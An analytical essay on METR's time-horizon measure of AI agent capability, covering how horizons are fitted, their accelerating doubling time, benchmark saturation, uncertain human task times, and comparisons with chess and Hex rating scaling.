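METR puts the 50% horizon of GPT-5, an OpenAI model released in August 2025, at 137 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives its 80% horizon as 25 minutes. These two figures are enough to reconstruct the curve of success rate against task length.

The 50% horizon of 137 minutes is log₂(137/25) = 2.45 doublings above the 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Since σ(1.386) = 0.8, the slope β is 1.386/2.45, or 0.565 per doubling. A one-hour task is 1.19 doublings below the 50% horizon, so the predicted success rate is σ(0.565 × 1.19), or 66%.

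The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The same calculation gives a β of 0.405, which means a much flatter curve.

| Time for a person | GPT-5's predicted success | Opus 4.5's predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% | 91% |
| 1 hour | 66% | 71% |
| 8 hours | 26% | 43% |

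Opus 4.5's 50% horizon is more than twice as long as GPT-5's, but its 80% horizon is only two minutes longer. On these curves, GPT-5 has the higher success rate for tasks under about 21 minutes.

That may be a product of the method. METR fits a separate β for each model, and a few unexpected failures on short tasks can flatten a model's curve. In a March 2026 note on modelling choices, METR's Alexander Barry tried a single β for all models. According to Nguyen and Fithian, this version predicted held-out results better. It also fixes the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons, so no model can double one without doubling the other. The conclusion that Opus 4.5 was no more reliable than GPT-5 on short tasks therefore depends partly on the choice of version.

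A 50% success rate at a given task length is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success on any one of them can be much higher or lower. METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes GPT-5's horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### From seven months to 3.6

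Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. Horizons had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The researchers were more confident in this slope than in any one model's horizon, because an unusually hard selection of tasks would lower all the horizons together.

They also noted that o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, was well above the line, a possible sign that progress had recently sped up. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, ryan_greenblatt put the doubling time at around 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. These figures are rough because such short periods contain few models. Kwa and colleagues had estimated 143 days from the 2024 models.

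METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks and increased the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The estimates for individual models changed, mainly because of the new tasks and random variation between runs. In March METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its measurements.

*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January revision, cited it as evidence that time horizons were growing tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold on the original trend. It attributed the faster growth to reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training used a sizable share of computing budgets.

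Growth in time horizons had not slowed by November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues published METR's update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a doubling time of 3.6 months and says that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

| Source | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
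| Kwa and colleagues | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 3.4-fold |
| ryan_greenblatt | 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| ryan_greenblatt | 2025, to August | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| Faisal, on METR's update | up to November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The acceleration surprised well-informed forecasters. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a forecast made only seven weeks earlier, when the longest measured horizon was Opus 4.5's, at about five hours. The 2019–2025 trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra, who has since joined METR, allowed for some acceleration and guessed 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40. In February, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was measured at around 12 hours. By November, the best models had horizons of about a working week, or 40 hours, close to Cotra's 80th percentile, though METR had measured them on different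 tasks.

The change of rate matters a lot for extrapolation. Kwa and colleagues had projected that the horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Reaching it from 40 hours in November 2026 would take just over two more doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would happen around mid-2027. Even at the original seven months, it would happen in early 2028, before the projected range begins.

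### Running short of long tasks

The table lists some of the horizons that METR has reported. They come from different versions of its task set and analysis, so small differences between them mean little. For example, tdo gives o3's horizon as 92 minutes, while Kwa and colleagues give 110 minutes.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes | |
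| o3 | 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes | |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | up to more than 20 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The intervals for the 2026 models are wide. The top of the interval for Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, is 6.5 times the bottom, a difference of 2.7 doublings. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that is almost ten months of progress. For Opus 4.6 the difference is 3.6 doublings, or 13 months.

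METR anticipated the problem. According to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks used to measure the original horizons had taken people eight hours or less. Even after the January expansion, only 31 tasks took eight hours or more, and in March Cotra described the benchmark as nearly saturated. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

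Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. If a model completes three of the five, the exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate on such tasks runs from 15% to 95%.

Running the model more often on the same five tasks would hardly improve the estimate. Nguyen and Fithian found that in METR's data, all of a model's attempts at a given task had the same result 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Most models either can do a particular task or can't, so a better estimate requires more tasks. Each new long task takes days of expert time to calibrate.

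To deal with draws, chess engine testers can choose unbalanced openings and play thousands more games overnight, but METR has no equally easy remedy. Cotra points out that the human times for the longest tasks are also more often guesses, and according to Faisal, so are most of the times in the November set. METR can now measure longer time horizons, but the human times it relies on are less certain at those lengths.

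Saturation also looks different on METR's chart than on a rating list. The top rating on the Swedish chess list levelled off, but the best models' time horizons kept rising while their error bars grew, so a reader who looks only at the points could easily miss the saturation.

### Does each doubling of human time make a task equally harder?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for the AI by the same amount, whether the increase is from one minute to two or from four hours to eight.

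Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They kept METR's S-shaped curve but replaced log t with f(log t), where f can bend to fit the data as long as longer tasks never become easier on average. f is the same for every AI. In their fuller model, each task can also be harder or easier than average for its length, and similar tasks can be harder or easier together.

The fitted f is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes. Between those two lengths, how long a task takes a person barely helps predict whether an AI can do it. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

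To check that they were not just fitting noise with a more flexible curve, they divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Both of their models were more accurate than METR's formula with a shared β on all 12 measures. Much of the gain came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4, and some of those horizons moved outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest AIs, the old and new curves were nearly the same.

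So the flat stretch mostly affects how we read the history from 2023 to 2024. It doesn't refute the finding of rapid growth, which Nguyen and Fithian explicitly accept.

They also compared METR's horizons with their own estimates of each AI's ability, which have no natural unit. After rescaling, the two were almost identical (R² = 0.996), and METR's horizons matched these estimates more closely than they matched the recalculated horizons. METR's chart therefore seems to track ability on these tasks very well, even where its labels in minutes are wrong.

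The labels matter again for the newest models. Nobody has shown that the straight line continues beyond about 30 hours, where the 228 tasks end, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why it must. If difficulty levelled off between one day and one week, a modest improvement could raise a model's horizon from a day to a week. Horizons might instead stall while models kept improving, if difficulty rose more steeply over that range.

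### How long do the tasks really take people?

METR's analysis treats each human completion time as exact, although it may come from only a few attempts or from an estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates the horizons and doubling times with this uncertainty included.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on horizons |
|---|---|
| include the uncertainty in human times | intervals 14% wider |
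| count failed human attempts | 28% to 47% longer |
| shift all times by the typical difference between people | 2.3 times longer or shorter |

No variation moved the doubling time by more than 10%.

In the original study, people succeeded in only 286 of their 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. With so many failures, averaging only the successful times makes the tasks look substantially shorter than they are, because it leaves out the people who would have needed longer.

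METR warns of an error in the opposite direction. The people it hired knew less about each task than someone who does similar work every day, so its times probably overstate how long such an expert would need. These errors may partly cancel out, but nobody knows by how much.

An error that multiplies every task's length by the same factor also multiplies every horizon by that factor, so the ratios between models' horizons, and therefore the doubling time, stay the same. A 2.3-fold error equals 1.2 doublings, which shifts the date at which models reach a given horizon by about eight months at the 2019–2025 rate, or a little over four months at the latest rate.

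An error that grows with task length would be more serious. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look too short. Time horizons rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, which is 11.7 doublings. If the longest tasks really took twice as long as METR estimated, there would be 12.7 doublings in the same period, and the doubling time would fall by about 8%. Over a shorter period with three or four doublings, the same error would cut the doubling time by a fifth or more.

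### Several curves fit the same points

A constant doubling time is also an assumption. METR reports that for models released up to March 2025, exponential growth fits much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. METR did not fit a curve that eventually levels off, because the data showed no slowdown, and without one, small changes in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

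The faster growth since then makes the choice of curve less clear. In February 2026 Jonas Moss reanalysed METR's data and found that several growth curves fitted about equally well. The data are compatible with one steady rate until 2024 and a faster one since, or with a rate that has been increasing all along. These curves lead to different forecasts. If the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, horizons will grow 100-fold in two years. If it shrinks to 2.4 months in the second year, they will grow 320-fold.

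Moss also argued that the 80% horizons were wrong by a factor of about ten. The 50% horizon is near the middle of the fitted curve, which usually has plenty of data on both sides. The 80% horizon depends more on the curve's shape, as comparing GPT-5 with Opus 4.5 shows.

METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a single faulty task could distort the result.

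### What METR says the number does not mean

METR rejects several other readings besides the idea that a horizon is how long an agent can work on its own.

An AI with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do everything a person can do in two hours. METR's tasks are mostly software work, and performance on other kinds of work may be very different.

The person in the comparison is also new to the project. METR suggests thinking of a freelancer or a new employee rather than someone who already knows the code and the team's recent discussions. Kwa and colleagues measured how much this matters by giving contractors real problems from METR's own software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, so a task that takes a contractor two hours might take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes. On these problems, the AI agents performed about as well as the contractors'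 times would predict.

METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, while most jobs involve other people and goals that a program can't score. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that AI can automate jobs with eight-hour days. When METR had people judge agents' work as a whole, instead of relying on automatic tests, performance dropped substantially.

Kwa and colleagues also rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Among tasks of similar length, models did worse on the messier ones. But they improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks, which suggests that messiness lowered time horizons without slowing their growth, at least up to early 2025.

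METR's chart leaves out some of the best models. When METR last updated the page, it had not published horizons for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. METR has limited staff, and a measurement usually takes at least one to two weeks.

### Other kinds of work

The time a task takes a person predicts its difficulty for AI much better in some fields than in others. When METR extended the method to other domains, it found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. In video understanding, the time a person needed barely predicted whether an AI succeeded. A horizon in hours means very little in such a case, because the AI may fail at many short tasks and complete many long ones. Nguyen and Fithian note that Matthias Mertens and colleagues found a similar result in 2026 for a broad range of economically useful tasks.

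Even within software, the growth rate of time horizons depends on the tasks. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects. Horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days on their own tasks over the same period. The benchmark's makers had estimated how long a maintainer would need for each problem, and Kwa and colleagues suspected that these estimates were too low, especially for the easier problems, which would exaggerate the growth.

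The November update added tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models had to design AI evaluations that METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of them useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

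Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the evaluation task, whereas a year earlier it had rated every model clearly below the bar. But there are only a few such tasks, and a handful of human grades isn't enough to estimate a doubling time. The 3.6-month figure applies to work that can be checked automatically, which is also the work that reinforcement learning is best suited to improving.

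Tests on employees' real work support the same conclusion. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its staff, not even the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on tasks its employees had given them than on those in METR's original set.

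Naam (2026) tried to measure this gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data OpenAI and Google had published on their internal use of AI. The 80% horizon on internal work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart for the same models were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

Those ratios probably overstate the difference in what the models can do. The longer horizons were converted from the Epoch index, not measured by METR. Employees also know their own projects, so they would finish a task much sooner than METR's contractors. If they are 5 to 18 times as fast, as was the case for METR's own software, a gap of 2 to 8 times would remain. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete as described. If these make up a fifth of the tasks at every length, even a perfect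 model can only just reach 80%.

Differences in context explain Naam's comparison of growth rates less well. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than an extrapolation from METR's chart would predict. Differences in context would shorten every model's horizon by about the same factor, without changing the growth rate. But a growing share of impossible or badly described tasks could hide real progress, especially if employees handed over more ambitious work as the models improved. The figures also cover only four months at one company.

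## Which lessons from engines apply to time horizons

Elo's formula for the chance of winning a game and METR's formula for the chance of completing a task produce the same S-shaped curve. Both may use that curve just because it is statistically convenient. But if long tasks behave like strong opponents for some deeper reason, the lessons of engine ratings should partly apply to AI agents.

### Task length as a rating

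Jacob Hilton proposes such a reason in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*. A long task has more steps than a short one, so it is more likely to contain a very hard step. Hilton assumes that the hardest step decides the outcome.

The proposal works like a lottery. The task draws n_T random numbers, which stand for the difficulty of its steps, and the AI model draws n_M numbers from the same distribution. The model completes the task if its highest number beats the task's highest. Each of the n_M + n_T numbers is equally likely to be the highest of all, so

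P(success) = n_M / (n_M + n_T).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the two counts as strengths. A model with three numbers has a 75% chance of beating a task with one.

Now suppose that n_T is proportional to t, the time a person needs for the task. If h is the model's 50% horizon, the formula becomes

P(success) = h / (h + t) = σ(ln h − ln t).

METR's formula is the same except for its fitted slope, β. Hilton's proposal fixes the slope at 1 in natural logarithms, or 0.69 per doubling of task length.

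To test this, Hilton ran METR's code on 14 AI models, from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Scaled so that the predicted slope is 1, their slopes ranged from 0.71 to 1.13 and averaged 0.86. Hilton expected values slightly below 1, because errors in the human times flatten the curve. Later models fit the prediction less well. On the same scale, the curves reconstructed earlier for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 have slopes of 0.82 and 0.58, although a few odd failures on short tasks could account for the 0.58.

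If the proposal is roughly right, the logarithm of a time horizon is a rating. Doubling the horizon doubles the model's strength, which adds 400 × log₁₀ 2, or about 120, rating points. METR's 2019–2025 trend would then be a gain of about 210 points a year, and its latest doubling time would give about 400 points a year. The top rating on the Swedish chess list rose by 54 points a year. Both kinds of rating describe odds of success, but one is measured against tasks and the other against chess opponents, so the comparison doesn't show that agents are improving several times as fast as chess engines did.

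### What a doubling of compute is worth

Hilton adapted the lottery from *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021). Jones credits it to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Jones studied Hex, a game in which two players place pieces on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. He trained about 200 networks with the AlphaZero method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 versions during training and played them against each other.

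Once a network was better than random, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 rating points, until it played perfectly. Ratings rose smoothly, though Jones had wondered whether they would jump when a network learned some key idea.

Jones summarises the result as a rule that a program with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of their games. The lottery gives exactly that figure if each player draws numbers in proportion to its compute, since 2/(2 + 1) = 2/3. That win rate corresponds to 120 points per doubling of compute. The measured slope is a little steeper, at about 150 points per doubling, which corresponds to a 70% score. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar results by Neumann and Gros for Connect Four and Pentago.

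Chess engines fit the lottery less well, because it predicts a gain of 120 Elo points from every doubling of thinking time, and their gains shrink. *Elo points gain from doubling time*, by Laskos, reports tests of the engine Komodo 5 against a fixed opponent, with 2,000 to 4,000 games at each setting. Komodo gained 107 points when its time per move doubled from half a second to one second, 93 from the next doubling and 81 from the one after. Stockfish 8 gained only about 14 points per doubling at much higher speeds.

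Part of the difference comes from draws, which are impossible in Hex. The experiments also differed in what they varied, as Jones increased training compute while the chess tests increased thinking time. Hilton calculated that ratings should rise by about 800 points a decade if computing power doubles every 18 months, and thought this a bit high for chess. Ratings on the Swedish list rose by about 540 points a decade, even with help from better software.

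Hilton's account of task length could be right even if the lottery model is wrong about compute, because the slope of METR's curves depends on how difficulty grows with task length, while the value of extra compute depends on how the AI is built and trained.

### A constant rate of failure

Toby Ord, a philosopher, explains the same curves differently in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in human minutes. Its success rate then falls as tasks get longer, in the way a radioactive sample decays, and its 50% horizon is its half-life:

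P(success) = 2^(−t/h).

Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes 50% of one-day tasks completes 25% of two-day tasks. This formula has no slope parameter to fit.

| Task length | Hardest step decides (Hilton) | Constant failure rate (Ord) |
|---|---|---|
| a quarter of the horizon | 80% | 84% |
| equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% |
| 2 times the horizon | 33% | 25% |
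| 4 times the horizon | 20% | 6% |
| 8 times the horizon | 11% | 0.4% |

The two accounts nearly agree on short tasks. Under Hilton's, the 80% horizon is 25% of the 50% horizon, and under Ord's it is 32%. METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 25%, but the difference between 25% and 32% is within the noise. The ratio was 18% for GPT-5 and 9% for Opus 4.5, both lower than either account predicts.

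Long tasks distinguish Hilton's account from Ord's much better, and METR already has many tasks that are long for its older models. A model with a 15-minute horizon that attempted 50 two-hour tasks would complete five or six of them on Hilton's account and probably none on Ord's. However, differences in difficulty can confound this test. If some two-hour tasks are much easier for AI than others, the model will complete the easy ones, and its average success rate will fall more slowly than Ord's formula predicts even if the failure rate is constant within each task.

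Repeated attempts at the same task can also help show why agents fail. If agents fail because of random slips, they should often complete a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, whereas if one step is too hard for them, they should fail every time. Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated attempts usually have the same result, which counts against random slips as the main cause. Records of where each attempt went wrong would be even better evidence.

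People's success rates don't fit a constant failure rate either. In METR's data, people completed about half the tasks that take 1.5 hours and more than 20% of those that take 12 hours. Ord says a constant failure rate predicts about 6% at 12 hours. But under that model, each doubling of task length squares the success rate, so three doublings give 0.4%, and the mismatch is larger than his essay suggests. People may be better at recovering from mistakes, or the average may combine strong workers, whose success falls slowly as tasks get longer, with weak ones, whose success falls fast.

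Ududec's *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling* fits a more flexible model of step-by-step failure, in which the failure rate can change during a task. Under METR's formula, groups of AI models deviate from the predictions in similar ways. Ududec's model removes that pattern, but groups of tasks still deviate from its predictions in similar ways, so it is still incomplete.

Neither Hilton nor Ord considers his account complete. Hilton thinks that in the ideal model, longer tasks would have more steps and the steps would be harder, but he doubts that the data can support the extra parameters. Ord regards a constant failure rate as a baseline for judging other explanations, and expects one of them to turn out better.

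### Converting a rating into human thinking time

If the logarithm of a time horizon behaves like a rating, steady gains in rating should appear as exponential growth in the horizon, measured in human hours. The chess example below is only an illustration of this, because engine ratings aren't linked to human ratings and METR times people on tasks, not games.

The conversion requires an estimate of how much better people play with more time. *A Tiebreak Win and the Problem of Draws* (2018) gives Regan's measurements of the quality of elite players' moves in fast tournaments. With a quarter of the usual time, quality fell by 200 to 210 points, or about 100 for each halving of the time.

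People, too, seem to gain less from extra time the more they already have. For a 60-move game, those tournaments allow 35 minutes, while world championships in rapid chess allow 25. The loss at the world championships was 280 to 290 points, and the extra loss from the shorter time works out at roughly 165 points per halving. Near the full time, Regan accepts an estimate that a cut of 25% to 30% lowers performance by about 30 points, or roughly 65 per halving.

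These figures will also vary between players. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) found that in three-minute online games, stronger players got a larger relative benefit from extra time. A slightly more treacherous position also affected the blunder rate more than a large change in the time available.

A hypothetical player is rated 2800 with two hours per game, and an engine starts at 2800 and gains 50 points a year. The table below shows how much time the player would need to score 50% against the engine. The middle column assumes that every doubling of time adds 100 points to the player's rating. The last column assumes that the first doubling adds 100 points and each later one adds a fifth less than the one before.

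| Year | Engine's rating | Time needed, constant returns | Time needed, shrinking returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2800 | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 2 | 2900 | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 4 | 3000 | 8 hours | 10 hours |
| 6 | 3100 | 16 hours | 34 hours |
| 8 | 3200 | 32 hours | about 300 hours |
| 9 | 3250 | 45 hours | about 2,600 hours |
| 10 | 3300 | 64 hours | no amount is enough |

With constant returns, the time needed doubles every two years. With shrinking returns, it doubles faster and faster, and in year 10 no amount of time is enough, because the gains from all possible doublings (100 + 80 + 64 and so on) add up to 500 points and the player can never get past 3300. If returns shrank by only 13% per doubling, as Komodo's did, the limit would be about 770 points above the starting level.

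The engine improves by the same 50 points every year. The last column rises so sharply because the player runs out of ways to use the extra time. An accelerating time horizon could have the same cause. If people make little progress on the hardest tasks however long they work, a small improvement in an AI model could correspond to a very large increase in human hours.

### Must time horizons become infinite?

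AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a model for predicting when AI will automate AI research, argues that AI systems will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length. The time horizon trend should therefore "eventually shoot to infinity", which requires each doubling to come more easily than the last.

Their model's forecast depends heavily on this assumption. The model extends METR's trend to the point where AI could replace a company's entire coding staff. By default, each doubling of the horizon requires 8% less progress than the one before. If every doubling requires the same amount, the predicted date of superintelligence moves from July 2034 to after 2045. The authors let users choose either setting, and they also consider slower growth in computing power and AI speeding up research.

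Such a small percentage makes a large difference in calendar time. If every doubling takes 3.6 months, twelve take 43 months. If the first takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 8% less time than the one before, twelve take less than 29 months, and infinitely many take only 45 months in total.

Forecasts also depend on how fast time horizons are growing now. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. This was one of several reasons his median date for full automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

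In AI Futures Project's discussion with readers, one of the authors defended the infinite horizon with a simple picture of two straight lines. After t hours of work, a person has reached a level of p₀ + pt and an AI a level of a₀ + at. The AI starts higher but gains less per hour, so the person overtakes it at

t = (a₀ − p₀) / (p − a).

Suppose the AI starts 10 points ahead and the person gains 1 point an hour. If the AI gains 0.5 points an hour, the person catches up after 20 hours. If it gains 0.9, catching up takes 100 hours, and if it gains 0.99, 1,000 hours. If it gains 1, the person never catches up. Ordinary, steady improvement in the AI's hourly gain therefore makes its time horizon infinite on a definite date, when that gain equals the person's.

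However, this is a relative horizon, the task length at which people start to do better than the AI, and it differs from METR's 50% horizon. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* calculates both from METR's data. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2.3 hours, but the model did better than METR's human workers on tasks of up to 4.5 hours. The relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. The relative horizon can become infinite as soon as the AI's success rate falls no faster with task length than people's does. This is a much weaker condition than the one for an infinite 50% horizon, which requires the AI's success rate to stop falling towards zero as tasks get longer.

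Hilton's run of METR's code gave the human workers a slope of 0.39 per doubling of task length, and the reconstructed slope for Opus 4.5 is 0.405. The two curves are so close to parallel that, if extended, they cross at a task length of more than 10,000 years. On eight-hour tasks, the predicted success rate is 43% for Opus 4.5 and 28% for the human workers, yet the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 was under five hours. The comparison is rough because the curves come from different versions of METR's tasks, and METR says its workers had weak incentives to finish long tasks. But it shows that an AI can outperform a group of people at practically every task length and still have a short 50% horizon.

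A reader in the AI Futures discussion made the related argument that an AI can be superhuman without an infinite time horizon. Chess engines surpassed people long ago, and their ratings have kept rising, but those ratings are still finite and the engines can't solve infinitely long puzzles. The reader estimated that one person does at most about ten years of uninterrupted software engineering in a career, so an AI with a reliable ten-year horizon would already be superhuman.

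Random errors are another reason to expect a finite horizon. If an agent has any fixed chance of an unrecoverable mistake per hour, its success rate approaches zero as tasks get longer. With one such mistake per 100 hours on average, Ord's formula gives a 50% horizon of 69 hours. With one per 1,000 hours, the horizon is 693 hours. The horizon can grow without limit as the error rate falls, but it is infinite only if the error rate reaches zero.

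Error recovery weakens this objection. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that an AI can keep finding and fixing its mistakes on software tasks with easily checked results. Beyond some point, this makes each doubling of the time horizon easier than the last, and the essay argues that current AIs are well past that point on such tasks. If the checks catch every mistake and the agent can fix whatever they catch, it can complete tasks of any length. On work that depends on judgment, an agent may not notice its mistakes, so more time to fix them would help much less.

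The infinite-horizon argument is therefore convincing for the comparison with people, but much weaker for the 50% horizon that METR reports. Horizons may still grow faster than exponentially for a while, because models get better at recovering from errors or because people run out of ways to use more time. METR's data up to late 2025 were inconclusive. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* found that, for the 50% horizon, a steady exponential had 55% of the statistical support and a curve that reaches infinity 45%.

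### Do equal steps mean equal progress?

In August 2026 Lewis argued that no current measure can show whether AI capability is growing steadily, speeding up or slowing down. That would require an interval scale, on which one unit always represents the same amount of improvement. Celsius is an interval scale for temperature, but Lewis argues that neither ratings nor time horizons provide one for capability.

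A rating has consistent units, but they measure winning. A small advantage in ability can produce a huge advantage in wins if small differences reliably decide the contest. Lewis imagines Alice, who is 10% more productive than Bob. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will almost always hire Alice, while one who can detect only differences of 50% will choose Bob nearly as often. Alice's "rating" as a job candidate differs greatly between the two employers, even though her productivity is the same.

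Lewis observes that each additional 6% of METR's tasks that a model completes corresponds to about one doubling of its time horizon, so a steady rise in the score becomes an exponential rise in the horizon. Lewis suggests that this happens because the time people need grows exponentially with a task's difficulty. The exponential curve may therefore reflect how people work, much as in the chess illustration.

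Lewis gives the horizon of Opus 4.5 as 293 minutes and that of Opus 4.6 as 719. If hours measured capability in equal units, this 426-minute increase would, strangely, be more progress than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Any quantity with a constant doubling time has this property, since each doubling adds as much as everything before it.

Lewis also questions the apparent acceleration in 2024. Around then, the best models moved past METR's shortest tasks to longer ones. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, the same rate of improvement would produce a steeper rise in the horizon. Lewis suspects that a change in the mix of tests caused a similar acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which case the agreement between the two measures doesn't confirm that progress sped up. This explanation is plausible for 2024, but it accounts less well for the further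 shortening of the doubling time since then, because the leading models had already passed the short tasks.

One commenter on Lewis's essay, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, replied that steady growth in a rating and exponential growth in a horizon are the same finding in different units. Lewis agrees that the two charts show essentially the same picture. The reply resolves an apparent contradiction, but it doesn't show in which unit, if either, equal increases represent equal gains in capability.

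A stronger reply is that many forecasts don't need equal units. If horizons have been doubling every 3.6 months, the forecast date for reaching 167 hours is the same whether we plot hours, logarithms or rating points. The size of a discontinuity, measured in years, doesn't depend on the unit either. Lewis's argument does undermine claims such as "AI improved twice as much this year as last year", because they depend on the unit chosen.

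Choosing the threshold is still difficult. Someone who predicts when AI will reach a one-month horizon has to explain what an AI with that horizon could do, which the trend doesn't show. Lewis recommends asking specific questions instead, such as how many security incidents AI causes. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* similarly advises tracking key milestones directly rather than combining them into one number.

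### One game and many kinds of work

Chess has fixed rules that determine who has won, but much of the work people care about has no such test. The time that work takes may also be a poor measure of how hard it is. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* gives the example of Claude Shannon, who took about five years to develop information theory, and Roald Amundsen, who took about three to sail the Northwest Passage. Those times alone don't show that Amundsen's achievement was three-fifths as hard.

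The essay also argues that problems with a known test of success tend to be easier than others, and that AI companies can train on them directly. Benchmarks would then overstate what AI can do on problems without such a test. One commenter answered that METR's trend is an observed pattern, which could predict well without any theory of why time should measure difficulty. That is a fair defence of extrapolating the trend on similar tasks, but it doesn't justify extending the trend to different work, and METR's results on tasks that require judgment are a reason for caution.

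An AI model's time horizon depends less on which other models METR has tested than an engine's rating depends on its pool of opponents, because a fixed set of tasks doesn't become harder when a new model comes out. But METR has to pay for harder tasks, while engine testers get harder opponents for free whenever someone releases a stronger engine.

Opponents can also look for weaknesses, as the adversaries that beat KataGo did. METR's tasks don't adapt to the agent, so a long time horizon is poor evidence of how an agent will cope with someone trying to trick it.

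METR's chart also leaves out specialised programs, because it covers general-purpose language models, so it doesn't show the longest task that any computer can do. For example, Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and a tournament game takes a person several hours, but the chart has no point for it.

The chess record also covers a single game as engines moved from handwritten evaluation to neural networks, whereas METR's chart follows one broad family of systems across many tasks. Chess can therefore show how a rating behaves when the technology changes, but not how well a score on one kind of work predicts performance on another.

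### Agent measures that resemble search depth

Close counterparts to search depth in AI agents are the number of steps they take, the number of tokens (short pieces of text) they generate, and the time they run without human help. These describe the agent's process. An agent that runs for 30 hours may have completed a very demanding project, or it may have struggled with something a better agent would have finished in one hour.

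Like nominal depth, step counts, token counts and running time depend on how a system is built. One scaffold may record a single step where another records five for the same work. Different models split the same text into different numbers of tokens, and faster chips shorten the running time without changing the work.

Better training can also reduce the computation needed during use. In Hex, Jones found that a program with ten times as much training compute could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search. Similarly, a more capable agent may need fewer tokens for the same task.

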